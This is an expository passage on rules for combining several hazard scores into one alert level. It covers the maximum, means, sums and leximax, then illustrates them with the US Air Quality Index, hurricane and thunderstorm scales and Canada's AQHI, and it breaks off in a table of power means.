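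The maximum also needs comparable dimensions. Its proof used the same φ for every score. Suppose the designer renumbers only the first dimension, changing 5 to 2 and 9 to 3 and keeping the other steps in order. A changes from (9, 1, 1, 1) to (3, 1, 1, 1) and B from (5, 5, 5, 5) to (2, 5, 5, 5), so the maximum now ranks B as worse instead of A.

EPA's 2024 revision had this effect on some pairs of smoky and high-ozone days because it changed the scale for particles but not for ozone. The worst-hazard rule therefore avoids depending on arbitrary numbering only to the extent that a 9 on one hazard's scale matches a 9 on another's.

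### Which rules suit which scales

In *Meaningful environmental indices* (2004), Udo Ebert and Heinz Welsch fixed the permissible changes of scale and derived the rules that remain valid under them, rather than testing one rule at a time. Welsch sets out the results.

They impose three conditions on the index. It must be continuous, so a tiny change in one variable cannot make it jump. It must preserve order, in either a weak or a strong form. And its ranking of any two situations must stay the same under every permissible change of scale.

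| Scales of the variables | Permissible changes | Rules that remain meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Interval, not comparable | Separate unit and zero for each | At best, ranking by one variable alone |
| Interval, comparable units | Separate zeros, one shared change of unit | Weighted sum or arithmetic mean |
| Ratio, not comparable | Separate unit for each | Weighted geometric mean |
| Ratio, comparable | One shared change of unit | Any rule whose ranking survives scaling all the variables together |
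| Interval and ratio mixed, not comparable | Separate changes for each | Only ranking by one variable alone |

The theory calls an index that ranks by one variable alone dictatorial, and such an index hardly combines anything. If the index must also pass the strong form of order, no rule works for interval scales that aren't comparable. The mixed case matters for water quality indices because some combine temperature with quantities of pollutants. These results imply that there is no meaningful way to combine them unless some outside fact links the two.

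Dutch data from 1980 and 1985 show why the geometric mean suits quantities of pollutants better than the plain mean. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The plain mean of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, which suggests an improvement. But if phosphorus is measured in units a tenth as large, its figures become 3,060 and 3,100, and the plain mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls either way, from 253.5 to 249.0 in the original units and from 801.6 to 787.4 with the smaller phosphorus unit. Multiplying one variable by ten multiplies the geometric mean for both years by the square root of ten, so their order cannot change.

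That makes the geometric mean consistent, but not necessarily a good alarm. For profile A it gives about 1.7, so it eclipses the 9 even more than the arithmetic mean does. Its consistency also depends on the scale having a true zero. On a scale from "low" to "high", the bottom step is just a label, so the result for ratio scales doesn't apply.

The table doesn't list the maximum, but its place follows from the earlier proof. A shared change of unit or zero point keeps the order of the scores, so the maximum passes the test whenever all the variables must change together, but not when they can change separately.

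Counting the variables on which one situation is worse than another does not require the variables to be comparable, because renumbering their scales, even each one separately, does not change the count. Welsch uses invented readings to show how this method can go wrong.

| | Pollutant 1 | Pollutant 2 | Pollutant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Year 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Year 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

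Judging which of two years is worse by counting the pollutants on which each is worse cannot serve as a combining rule, because it can rank years in a circle. With three pollutants, year 2 can be worse than year 1 on two of them, year 3 worse than year 2 on two, and year 1 worse than year 3 on two. No set of single numbers, one for each year, could match this circular ranking.

Rescaling alone does not make the variables comparable. Some indices divide each variable by its highest observed value, but a new record then changes all the earlier scores. Fixed reference values, such as legal limits, avoid this problem, though Welsch points out that choosing them is always somewhat arbitrary. If no rule is meaningful for the data, he suggests computing many indices with different scalings and formulas and reporting how many show an improvement.

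### Meaningful and still not useful

Roberts and colleagues apply these ideas to the US Air Quality Index and conclude that it seems meaningful to call today's air worse than yesterday's when carbon monoxide scored 230 today and ozone scored 209 yesterday. The EPA has set the scales so that equal values correspond to the same point relative to health effects, and changing the unit of volume does not change the values.

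They then distinguish meaningful statements from useful ones. Suppose one policy would produce sub-indices of (25, 25, 301, 25, 25) and another would produce 300 for all five pollutants. The first is "Hazardous" and the second only "Very Unhealthy", although a small measurement error could account for the difference between 300 and 301. They argue that the statement that the first policy leaves worse air may be meaningful, but it does not help anyone choose between the two.

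They think the average might be more useful here, and that comparisons of it are meaningful too. Both claims need care. The first policy leaves one pollutant at a hazardous level, yet its average is 80.2, which would be "Moderate" on the present bands.

Their argument for meaningfulness also covers only a change in the unit of volume, but EPA's breakpoints were a choice too. Over five pollutants, a day with 140 µg/m³ of particles and no other pollution averaged 39 on the old breakpoints and averages 43 on the new ones. A day with ozone and nitrogen dioxide both at 100 and no other pollution averages 40 on both, so the revision reverses the order of the two days. The new values can fairly be called a correction rather than a relabelling, because EPA moved the breakpoints in response to new evidence. But the old ones at 200 and 300 came from drawing a straight line, and an average would have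 depended on that line for 25 years.

Roberts and colleagues are firmer about a simpler index that rates each pollutant from 1 to 5. They argue that such a scale is probably only ordinal, so comparing averages on it is meaningless.

### A checklist

A designer can run the tests in the sequence below, because a rule that passes the order test needs very few checks for eclipsing and ambiguity.

1. Order: raise each score by a single step in every profile and confirm that the result never falls. Any larger rise is a series of single steps, so 768 comparisons are enough for four dimensions with four steps each.
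2. Eclipsing: try the profiles with one score at its limit and the rest at the bottom, such as (8, 0, 0, 0). If all four give an unacceptable result, so does every other profile with an unacceptable score.
3. Ambiguity: try the worst profile that has no unacceptable score, here (7, 7, 7, 7). If its result is acceptable, no milder profile can raise a false alarm.
4. Relabelling: decide which changes of scale the scores permit and whether the dimensions must change together, then look for two profiles that swap places. One swap proves that the rule fails. A pass needs a general argument, like the one for the maximum.

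The table applies these checks to four rules, with a limit of 8 for each hazard and each combined result. It treats the scores as ordinal and the dimensions as comparable.

| Test | Maximum | Mean | Sum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, weak form | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Order, strict form | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fails if a score is 0 |
| No eclipsing | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
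| No ambiguity | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relabelling | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A lookup table passes the relabelling test because its entries are tied to the steps themselves, whatever numbers the steps carry. Whether it passes the other tests depends on its entries. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox has proposed further conditions for tables of likelihood and severity. A rule can pass all four tests and still produce an alert level that doesn't show readers which hazard caused it.

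## Reporting the worst hazard

The US Air Quality Index applies the worst-hazard rule every day. Suppose a city's sub-indices are 132 for fine particles, 115 for ozone and 41 for nitrogen dioxide. The city reports the highest value, 132, and its category, "Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups", which covers 101 to 150. If the city uses colours, it shows this category in orange. It names fine particles as the main pollutant and, because the index is above 100, must also list the groups most sensitive to particles.

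Ozone is also in the orange band, but the city doesn't have to mention it. If it leaves ozone out, it can also leave out the people most sensitive to ozone.

The eCFR rules let an agency drop a pollutant from the calculation if its sub-index stays below 50 for a season or a year. Because the index is the highest sub-index and the green band runs up to 50, this can't change the colour as long as the pollutant stays that low. If the index were an average, dropping a low score would raise it.

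The same day illustrates how the maximum performs on the four tests. If nitrogen dioxide rises from 41 to 90, the index stays at 132, so the rule passes the order test only in its weak form. The colour turns red or worse exactly when some pollutant exceeds 150, which rules out eclipsing and ambiguity. Particles remain the highest-scoring pollutant under any renumbering applied equally to all pollutants.

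### Changes below the top

A rule that gives profiles A and C the same score is a poor guide for someone trying to clean up the air. If the city in the example cut its ozone sub-index from 115 to 60, the published index would stay at 132. If it instead cut its particle sub-index by 42 points, from 132 to 90, the published index would drop only 17 points, to 115, because ozone would then have the highest sub-index. Roberts and colleagues were considering the same problem when they compared one pollutant at 301 with five at 300.

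The usual reply is that the index is meant to inform the public rather than to guide pollution control. EPA's *Air Quality Index Reporting* (1999), the notice that gave the index its present name, states that the index "has no bearing on pollution control requirements for specific sources" and describes it as a way to give the public easily understood medical advice. The maximum shows whether any pollutant is at a harmful level, and officials who manage pollution can look at the concentrations.

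EPA had a legal reason to stress the distinction. A court had just sent back the 1997 limits for ozone and particles, and the agency wanted to show that it could still revise the index. But a footnote in the same notice makes the distinction less clear, because index values of 200, 300 and 400 were the basis for emergency levels at which some areas had to carry out contingency plans. So the reply works for an index used in a daily public report, but not for one a government uses to decide when to restrict factories or cars.

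The required report covers the previous day, which limits its use even as advice to the public. Forecasts and hourly updates would help people plan, but they are optional, though recommended.

### More hazards, more false alarms

The proof that the maximum avoids ambiguity assumes that every score is correct. Real measurements contain errors, and a worst-hazard rule raises the alarm if an error makes any one score too high.

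Suppose a system tests four hazards, all of them safe, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four tests correctly give no alarm is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. The system therefore gives a false alarm 18.5% of the time. With n hazards and a false-alarm rate of α for each, the formula is:

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26.5% for six hazards, 40.1% for ten, and more than 50% for 14. A system that tested four hazards daily would give about 68 false alarms in a year of safe days, compared with 18 for a single hazard. The same calculation applies to an AI developer that tests a model in four domains and adds safeguards if any test is positive.

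The combined rate depends on whether the four tests err independently. It would stay at 5% if they always erred on the same days and rise to 20% if no two ever erred on the same day.

Measurement error also tends to make the published number too high. If four pollutants all have a true sub-index of 100, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the four measurements will average about 110.

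A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for each hazard, but this also causes more missed alarms. To bring the combined false-alarm rate for four independent tests back down to 5%, each test's rate must drop to about 1.27%. The table compares four procedures, assuming that measurement errors are independent and normally distributed and that a dangerous hazard is three standard deviations above a safe one.

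| Procedure for each of four hazards | False alarm when all are safe | Dangerous hazard missed by its own test |
|---|---|---|
| One test, 5% false-alarm rate | 18.5% | 9% |
| One test, 1.27% false-alarm rate | 5% | 22% |
| Two tests at 5%, both must be positive | 1% | 17% |
| Average of two measurements, 1.27% false-alarm rate | 5% | 2% |

The stricter single test more than doubles the misses. A second measurement does better because it adds information, and averaging the two gives fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the original procedure. But repeating the test takes time and money, and a storm may arrive first. Averaging also reduces only errors that vary from one measurement to the next, so it won't correct an instrument that always reads too high.

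A designer could also split the 5% unequally, allowing a 3.5% false-alarm rate for the deadliest hazard and 0.5% for each of the other three. The higher limit means the system misses the deadliest hazard less often. The combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the separate rates, so it stays at or below 5% even if the errors are related.

### Breaking ties with the second-worst hazard

One repair is to break ties in the highest score by comparing the second-highest scores, then the third-highest, and so on. This tie-break ranked C above A in the relabelling test. It is called leximax, short for "lexicographic maximum", because it compares sorted profiles the way a dictionary orders words. With four hazards scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, the maximum can take only 11 values, while leximax separates profiles into 1,001 ranks.

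Leximax still compares the worst hazard first, so it ranks (10, 0, 0, 0) above (9, 9, 9, 9), just as the ordinary maximum does. It therefore doesn't resolve objections to that ranking.

Leximax makes more difference when the scores are coarse, because ties are more common. Two cities rarely have exactly the same air quality index, so a tie-break on the numbers would seldom be needed. A day with sub-indices of 133, 20 and 10 would still rank above the day in the earlier example, with 132, 115 and 41. Leximax would reverse that order if it were applied to the colour bands, since the day in the earlier example has two pollutants in orange and the other has one. Both days would still be published as orange, but the ranking could help an official with one team of inspectors decide which of several orange cities to send it to.

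### Raising the level when hazards coincide

The other fix is to raise the level when several hazards are high at once. The Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, a proposal for rating hurricanes, does this.

US forecasters rate hurricanes from 1 to 5 on the Saffir-Simpson scale, which uses only wind speed. Hurricanes also bring heavy rain and storm surge, which is seawater that the storm pushes ashore. Bloemendaal and colleagues (2021), in *Adequately reflecting the severity of tropical cyclones*, cite research that attributes 49% of deaths from US hurricanes to surge, 27% to rain and only 8% to wind. Their scale gives each of the three hazards its own category from 0 to 5, then combines them under three conditions:

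1. The final category is never lower than the highest hazard category.
2. If two hazards share a category of 3 or higher and the third hazard is lower, the final category is one above the shared category.
3. The final category is 6 if at least two hazards are in Category 5, or if one is in Category 5 and the other two are in Category 4.

Hurricane Florence reached North Carolina in 2018 with winds of 41 metres per second, a surge of 3.35 metres and about 913 millimetres of rain. Those figures put it in Category 1 for wind, 4 for surge and 5 for rain. Its final category is 5, the highest of the three, compared with 1 on the Saffir-Simpson scale. Category 6 would have required a second hazard in Category 5 or wind in Category 4.

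To automate the rule, Bloemendaal and colleagues convert each hazard's category to points and add them. Adding the category numbers themselves would not work, because a storm rated 2-2-2 would score 6 and outrank one rated 5-0-0, which would score 5. In the Florence example, Category 1 is worth 0.5 points, Category 4 is worth 20 and Category 5 is worth 40, so two hazards in Category 4 earn as many points as one in Category 5. Two hazards in Category 5 earn 80 points, as does one in Category 5 with two in Category 4. The paper gives Florence's total as 65.5, although its three values add up to 60.5, and both totals are below 80.

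The written conditions don't cover a storm like Hurricane Matthew (2016), which was in Category 4 for all three hazards. Condition 2 requires the third hazard to be lower, so read literally, it would leave Matthew at 4, while a milder storm rated 4-4-3 would get a 5. That would fail even the weak order test. Adding points avoids this because a worse hazard never lowers the total, and the paper puts Matthew in Category 5.

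Condition 1 prevents the scale from eclipsing a hazard. The scale fails the ambiguity test by design, since a storm rated 3-3-1 gets a 4 even though none of its hazards is that severe. It also allows ties between different storms, such as Hurricane Irma (5-4-1) and Tropical Storm Allison (0-1-5), which both get a 5.

Among the landfalls from 1996 to 2018 that the paper rates, 14 storms reach Category 5 or 6. Using the highest of the three hazard categories would have given 11 of them the same rating. The other three, Matthew, Michael and Wilma, gained a category because their hazards coincided. Most of the improvement over Saffir-Simpson therefore comes from counting surge and rain at all.

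The hazard categories are less well supported than the rule that combines them. The wind thresholds are based on extensive research, but no equivalent research existed for surge and rain. Bloemendaal and colleagues based the top thresholds, 4 metres of surge and 750 millimetres of rain, on destructive past storms and spaced the middle ones evenly. Small changes to these thresholds could affect whether two hazards share a category, and so whether the storm moves up a category. Bloemendaal and colleagues also report that 16 of the 20 costliest US storms reach Category 3 or higher on the new scale, but some of those storms were used to set the thresholds, which weakens this result as support for the scale.

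The extra category also doesn't measure how hazards interact. A high surge can stop rivers from draining into the sea, so that rain causes an inland flood that neither hazard would have caused alone. The scale rates surge and rain separately, so it would miss such a flood if both were in low categories.

### How people responded to the hurricane scale

In *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025) showed 4,000 residents of US coastal states warnings for ten invented hurricanes. Half the warnings used the Saffir-Simpson category and half used the new scale, and each participant saw only one kind. Both kinds gave the wind speed, surge height and rainfall in figures. The new-scale warnings also gave a category for each hazard and a final category.

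People who saw the new scale correctly identified the main hazard for an average of 3.7 of the ten storms, compared with 1.3 for the other group. Only one answer counted as correct in the quiz, even when two hazards were equally severe. More lenient marking raised the overall average from 2.5 to 5, and the group that saw the new scale still scored higher.

The new scale raised people's intention to evacuate for some storms and lowered it for others. For the four storms that the new scale rated at least two categories higher, the average intention to leave was 4.3 out of 5 with the new scale and 4.1 with the old one. For the two storms with the same category on both scales, it was 2.7 with the new scale and 3.1 with the old. The researchers had expected no difference for these two storms. They suggest that an eight-foot surge may sound dangerous until a warning labels it "Category 2". The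 drop may be harmless for weak storms, but they also found lower intentions for storms in Category 3, when people often decide to leave.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the combined number, because the same group also saw the separate categories. A third group that saw only the final category would have helped. The experiment was also a weak test of raising the level when hazards coincide, because the new scale gave a higher category than the worst-hazard rule for only one of the ten storms, rated 4-5-5. And the participants were saying what they would do in an imaginary storm, so they may act differently in a real one.

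### Tornadoes, wind and hail

The Storm Prediction Center, a US government forecasting office, publishes a daily severe thunderstorm outlook with five levels: Marginal, Slight, Enhanced, Moderate and High. For the first two days, its forecasters separately estimate the chances of a tornado, severe wind and severe hail within 25 miles of any point. Since March 2026, they have also given each hazard an intensity level, which describes how bad the event would be if it happened. According to Mesonet's *Day 1 Tornado Outlook*, intensity level 2 for tornadoes means conditions that could produce one rated EF3 or higher on a damage scale that ends at EF5.

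The Storm Prediction Center's *SPC Convective Outlooks* has a separate conversion table for each hazard. These are some of the entries:

| Forecast | Tornado | Wind | Hail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, below intensity level 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 30%, below intensity level 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 30%, intensity level 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 45%, intensity level 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The tables have no entries for combinations of hazards. For an earlier version, Weather Underground explained that the highest category applies when more than one is valid. At that time, a 45% chance of each of the three hazards meant High, but a 45% chance of only wind and hail meant Moderate. A still older table in the Storm Prediction Center's *Day 1, 2 and 3 Convective Outlooks* joined the three hazards with "or", so any one of them was enough to reach a level, which amounts to the same rule. The current tables fit this rule too.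 For example, the outlook would be level 4 for an area with a 45% chance of wind at intensity level 2 (level 4), a 15% chance of hail below intensity level 1 (level 2) and a 5% chance of a tornado below intensity level 1 (level 2).

Each conversion table combines the likelihood and intensity of one hazard into a level, and the overall level is the highest among the hazards. In the National Weather Service announcement of the change, forecaster Evan Bentley explained that the outlook can now convey a threat with low probability but high intensity. For example, a 5% chance of a tornado rises from level 2 to level 3 when the intensity level is 2.

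The outlook for the third day ahead uses a different method because forecasters are less certain at that range. They estimate only the chance that at least one of the three hazards will occur. Suppose the chances are 30% for wind, 30% for hail and 5% for a tornado, all below intensity level 1. Each hazard alone is at level 2, so reporting the worst hazard gives level 2. If the hazards were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 53%, which the third-day table converts to level 3. The level could then fall from 3 to 2 as the day approached, even though the expected weather had not changed. Wind and hail often come from the same storm, so the real combined chance would probably be lower. If they always came together, the two methods could agree.

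Readers can also misunderstand the order of the levels, even though the rule preserves it. Krocak, Ernst and colleagues (2021), in *The National Weather Service Storm Prediction Center's Convective Outlook*, reviewed surveys in which people ranked the five words by risk. The most common order was Slight, Marginal, Moderate, Enhanced, High, which reverses the first two levels and the next two. So a forecast that worsens from Enhanced to Moderate sounds like an improvement to many people. Adding numbers to the words did not fix this in one experiment, but replacing the words with numbers seemed to.

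## Adding or averaging the hazards

A weighted sum, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, includes every hazard, even those the worst-hazard rule leaves out. If the weights add up to one, the sum is a weighted average and stays on the original scale. Dividing an equally weighted sum by the number of hazards doesn't change the ranking, so profile B = (5, 5, 5, 5) ranks above profile A = (9, 1, 1, 1) whether the scores are added or averaged.

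The advantage of adding or averaging is that reducing any hazard improves the result. In the earlier example, a city had US sub-indices of 132, 115 and 41, and cutting the ozone sub-index from 115 to 60 did not change the published index. An equally weighted average would have dropped from 96 to 78. But an average of 96 is in the "Moderate" band, although two of the three pollutants are in a worse band.

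### What a weight means

Designers often choose weights by asking which components matter most. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, cite OECD guidance that recommends this, but argue that it is a mistake whenever the index is a weighted sum.

If hazard 1 falls by one point, hazard 2 has to rise by w₁/w₂ points to keep the index the same, whatever the starting scores. The weights therefore set a fixed rate of exchange between the hazards. If particles have a weight of 0.6 and ozone has 0.4, a two-point fall in particles always offsets a three-point rise in ozone. A designer who chose 0.6 because particles seemed more important probably didn't consider that this sets the same trade-off everywhere on the scale.

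A rate of exchange depends on the units of measurement, but importance doesn't. Munda and Nardo illustrate this with a sustainability index that combines a country's GDP with its percentage of protected species. Suppose the designers decide that an extra €100 million of GDP makes up for losing one percentage point of protected species. If they measure GDP in euros, the weight for species must be 100 million times the weight for GDP. If they switch to GDP per person, the same trade-off in a country of a million people is €100 per person, so the ratio of the weights drops to 100 even though the designers value species and income as they did before.

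Converting GDP to a common scale doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the designers express each country's GDP as a percentage of the highest. If the leader has a GDP of €100 billion, €100 million is worth 0.1 points. If they use GDP per person and the leader has €32,000, €100 is worth about 0.31 points. To keep the same trade-off, they would have to triple the weight of species relative to GDP.

Sub-indices for air pollution have a similar problem. Suppose an index gives equal weights to the US sub-indices for particles and ozone. When both pollutants are in the "Good" band, an extra 1 µg/m³ of particles adds about 5.6 points, and ozone must fall by 6 parts per billion (ppb) to offset it. In the "Unhealthy" band, the same increase in particles adds 0.7 points, and ozone must fall by only about 0.27 ppb. The fall in ozone needed to offset the same increase in particles therefore differs more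 than twentyfold between the two bands. That could be right if harm rises unevenly, but EPA didn't choose its breakpoints to set this trade-off.

Munda and Nardo recommend deriving the weights in a weighted sum from trade-offs between hazards. The designers find two situations that they consider equally bad and solve for the weights. For example, if a panel judges that scores of (6, 2) are as bad as (4, 5), then 6w₁ + 2w₂ = 4w₁ + 5w₂, so 2w₁ = 3w₂. If the weights add up to one, they are 0.6 and 0.4. An index with n hazards needs n − 1 such judgments. The method also requires scores that are free of uncertainty and have meaningful distances between them, so it can't use steps such as "low" and "high". Munda and Nardo think this difficulty is probably why designers keep basing weights on importance instead.

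Designers who want weights to express importance need a rule that compares situations in pairs. Each hazard counts as a vote for the situation in which it is worse, and its weight is the size of that vote. Munda and Nardo favour rules that rank first any situation that beats every other in these pairwise votes. Such rules work even on ordinal scales, but they can lose information about how much worse a hazard is. With equal votes, B beats A by three to one, and would still do so if A's first hazard rose to 10. Voting can also rank situations in a circle, as it did with Welsch's three years of readings. In an alert system, a vote between two days also doesn't determine which level either day should get.

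### Low scores can offset a dangerous one

A rate of exchange between dimensions lets a good score on one make up for a bad score on another. Munda and Nardo point out that in a sustainability index with such a rate, clean air can compensate for a loss of drinking water. In an alert system that averages hazard scores, three low scores can offset a dangerously high one, so the average hides the danger, an effect called eclipsing.

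Changing the weights so that one severe hazard can reach the limit on its own leaves the others with little effect on the score. With a limit of 8, profile A reaches the limit only if the first hazard has a weight of at least 0.875. If the other three share the remaining 0.125 equally, the profile (1, 10, 1, 1) scores less than 1.4.

Adding the scores without dividing avoids this problem, but the earlier tests showed that it causes ambiguity. Both the sum and the average change when a designer includes another low-scoring hazard.

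### Adding risks of death

Adding is easiest to justify when the terms already share a unit. For example, Canada's Air Quality Health Index (AQHI) adds estimated increases in the risk of death from three pollutants. The index runs from 1 to 10, with "10+" for anything higher, and is divided into Low (1 to 3), Moderate (4 to 6), High (7 to 10) and Very High (10+). According to the Government of Canada's *About the Air Quality Health Index (AQHI)*, it began replacing an older index in June 2007.

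The older index reported one pollutant at a time and used official air quality objectives, some of them from the 1970s. *Improving the Canadian Air Quality Index (AQI) Formulation* (Economou, 2007) cites a Toronto Public Health report that attributed early deaths and hospital admissions in Toronto to air pollution. More than 92% of them occurred when the index read "good" or "very good". Part of that figure must reflect how common such readings were, and a different combining rule wouldn't change that. But "very good" is hard to defend as a description of air that still harms people, and Economou notes that research had found no safe threshold for most pollutants.

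Taylor (2018), in *The Air Quality Health Index (AQHI) and the AQHI-Plus*, gives the formula for the new index:

AQHI = (10 / 10.4) × 100 × [(e^(0.000871 × NO₂) − 1) + (e^(0.000537 × O₃) − 1) + (e^(0.000487 × PM2.5) − 1)]

NO₂ (nitrogen dioxide) and O₃ (ozone) are in ppb and PM2.5 is in µg/m³, all averaged over the previous three hours. The coefficients come from the relationship between daily deaths and pollution in ten large Canadian cities. Each bracketed term is the estimated fractional increase in deaths from one pollutant, and multiplying by 100 turns it into a percentage. The factor 10/10.4 scales the total so that an increase of 10.4% gives an index of 10.

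The table works through one invented reading.

| Pollutant | Concentration | Added risk of death | Index from this pollutant alone, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide | 30 ppb | 2.65% | 3 |
| Ozone | 50 ppb | 2.72% | 3 |
| Fine particles | 30 µg/m³ | 1.47% | 1 |
| Total | | 6.84% | 7 |

Each pollutant alone would rate as Low, but together they rate as High. This is ambiguity by the definition used so far, but the High rating may be correct here. If the three estimates are right and the risks can be added, a person faces the same added risk as from one pollutant that raises deaths by 6.84%. If the readings held all day, the US index would give this air 90, or "Moderate", because it would count only the particles.

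The coefficients also fit Munda and Nardo's account of weights. At low concentrations, 1 ppb of nitrogen dioxide adds about as much risk as 1.8 µg/m³ of particles. Researchers estimated that ratio from data on deaths, so nobody had to decide which pollutant was more important.

This argument depends on being able to separate the pollutants' effects. Traffic can raise nitrogen dioxide and particles on the same day, so a study that looks at each pollutant alone may attribute some of the same deaths to both. Adding the two estimates would then count those deaths twice. The evidence is also weaker at high values. *Wildfire Smoke and the Air Quality Health Index (AQHI)* (2021), a fact sheet from the BC Centre for Disease Control, explains that an index of 7 is known to be much unhealthier than 3, but that nobody knows whether 17 is much unhealthier than 13. Such high values are rare, which is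 why the published scale stops at 10+.

### How well the sums track deaths

In its January 2026 report, WHO presents the Canadian index as a model and concludes that health-based indexes have several advantages over conventional ones. It advises governments to develop them where feasible and to adapt them to local pollution and health risks, rather than copy Canada's coefficients.

The conclusion is based on a targeted review of the literature and on expert judgment. According to WHO, the team searched PubMed, a database of medical research, in October 2024 and added reports not published in journals. A writing group with expertise in fields from toxicology to communication assessed the material, and outside reviewers commented on a draft. A targeted review leaves its writers freer to choose what to include than a systematic review does, and the search was 15 months old when the report came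 out.

After that search, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) published a large comparison, *Improved global air quality health index*, using data on 19.8 million deaths in 482 cities across 12 countries and territories. They built an index from a statistical model that estimates the effects of four pollutants together, which addresses the double counting. They compared it with an index that uses separate estimates for each pollutant, as they say Canada's does, and with the US, Chinese and EU indices, which take the highest sub-index.

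The joint index had the strongest association with mortality when tested on deaths not used to build the models. The index from separate estimates came second, ahead of all three worst-hazard indices. The joint index was also the only one for which the risk of death rose roughly in proportion to the index value. For the others, the risk tended to level off or even fall at high values, where warnings matter most.

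These results favour adding risks over taking the worst pollutant, at least for predicting deaths. But both health-based indices were built using estimates of deaths, whereas the worst-hazard indices use fixed breakpoints. A test on asthma attacks might have ranked them differently. The comparison also doesn't show whether people who see a better index protect themselves better. According to HCPLive's *Improving Air Quality Indices for Personalized Health Warnings from Pollution Exposure*, the cardiologist Sanjay Rajagopalan and colleagues argue that both kinds of index usually give everyone the same message, regardless of their work, language or understanding of health advice.

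Switching to a sum can also delay the date when a country appears to meet an air quality target. *Toward healthy air quality under CMIP6 scenarios* models China's future air under several emission paths. On the cleanest path, the worst-hazard index reaches one of WHO's interim targets nationally around the 2040s, and an index of combined risk reaches it about ten years later. The combined index improves more slowly where particles fall but ozone stays high. Some of the gap comes from the method, because counting the risk from a second pollutant can only add to the total.

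### Wildfire smoke in British Columbia

Canada's index, which adds the hazards from three pollutants, caused problems when one pollutant rose far above the others. Taylor describes complaints from small communities in British Columbia that the index did not reflect the danger of smoke. Its coefficients were based on data from large cities, mostly in central and eastern Canada, and the coefficient for particles was the smallest of the three.

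Small towns noticed first because they have less nitrogen dioxide from traffic, so smoke there has to be much thicker before the formula produces the same advice. Suppose a city has 20 ppb of nitrogen dioxide and 30 ppb of ozone before any smoke arrives. Particles need to reach about 68 µg/m³ for the index to round to 7, the start of the High category. In a small town with the same ozone but only 3 ppb of nitrogen dioxide, they would need to reach about 98 µg/m³.

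The province first adjusted the index in 2016. After a summer of heavy smoke and more complaints in 2017, its disease control agency developed a new version, which the province introduced as a pilot in May 2018:

AQHI-Plus = one-hour PM2.5 ÷ 10, rounded up to a whole number

British Columbia calculates both the three-pollutant sum and this particle-only value every hour and publishes the higher one. The particle-only value also changes faster, because it uses one hour of readings instead of three. In the small town, 80 µg/m³ of particles gives a sum of 6, or Moderate, but a particle-only value of 8, or High.

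The Weather Network's *Why the air quality index needs an upgrade*, a CBC News article from the summer of 2023, reports that Toronto had an index of 4 on the morning of 16 August, when fine particles were at 42.6 µg/m³. The provincial table that BCCDC publishes gives 5 for 41 to 50 µg/m³. Both 4 and 5 are Moderate and carry the same health advice, so the amendment would have changed Toronto's number but not its category.

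The formula adds the three pollutants' contributions, although the article also attributes the low reading to averaging. The other two pollutants can therefore never pull the result below what particles alone contribute. At 42.6 µg/m³, particles contribute only about 2 points, because the estimated increase in deaths is about 2.1%. The reading was low because the formula assigns so few points to that concentration of particles, so a sum can understate a hazard without any averaging.

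Whether that rate was wrong depends on which harm the index should reflect. Health researchers, with funding from British Columbia's environment ministry, compared the original index with four possible amendments in 32 of the province's health areas over the wildfire seasons from 2010 to 2017. They took each version's highest hourly value in every 48-hour period and tested how well it predicted five daily counts: deaths from all causes, doctor visits for circulatory problems, visits for respiratory problems, visits for asthma, and prescriptions filled for salbutamol, an asthma reliever.

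All the versions were associated with all five outcomes. The original summed index fitted deaths and circulatory visits best, while the one-hour particle-only version fitted the asthma-related outcomes best. The researchers recommended the particle-only version because people with asthma and other common lung conditions are especially susceptible to smoke. Giving priority to breathing problems is a reasonable judgment for a smoke warning. The province had developed the amendment from data on the same eight seasons, so later seasons would provide a stronger test.

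A follow-up study looked at the cooler months of the same years, when homes burn wood for heat. In 11 areas with heavy woodsmoke, the amended index again fitted the two asthma outcomes better than the original. The results were sensitive to how the researchers adjusted for temperature, which matters because cold weather brings both more wood fires and more illness. The province has since piloted the amendment year-round.

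In 2023, The Weather Network reported that every province and territory except Ontario, Alberta and Quebec had adopted British Columbia's approach. Sarah Henderson of BCCDC called it "maybe a Band-Aid solution" until the country could discuss what the index should become. By May 2026, the Government of Canada was describing a particle-only calculation as its method for wildfire smoke.

Its description differs slightly in that the index switches to particles alone during a smoke event. Taking the higher of the sum and the particle-only value is safer. In the worked reading above, the sum is 7 and the particle-only value is 3, so switching would turn a High warning into a Low one. Taking the maximum prevents that and keeps the index order-preserving, because a rise in any pollutant can't lower either value.

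With the amendment, AQHI values no longer share the unit that justified adding the hazards. A 5 from the sum means an estimated increase in deaths of about 5%, while a 5 from the particle-only formula means a concentration between 41 and 50 µg/m³. The amendment also protects only particles from being eclipsed. A steady 120 ppb of ozone with no other pollution gives an AQHI of 6, or Moderate, but would be "Very Unhealthy" on the US index. The two countries define their categories differently, so the Canadian rating isn't necessarily too low, but the amendment wouldn't raise it.

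### Between the average and the maximum

British Columbia combines a sum and a maximum by calculating both. A power mean instead uses one formula that can move gradually from the average to the maximum:

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. As p grows, the highest score carries more weight and the result approaches that score. Leaving out the division by n gives a power sum, which also approaches the highest score, but from above.

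| Exponent p | A, power mean | B, power mean | A, power sum | B, power sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 |
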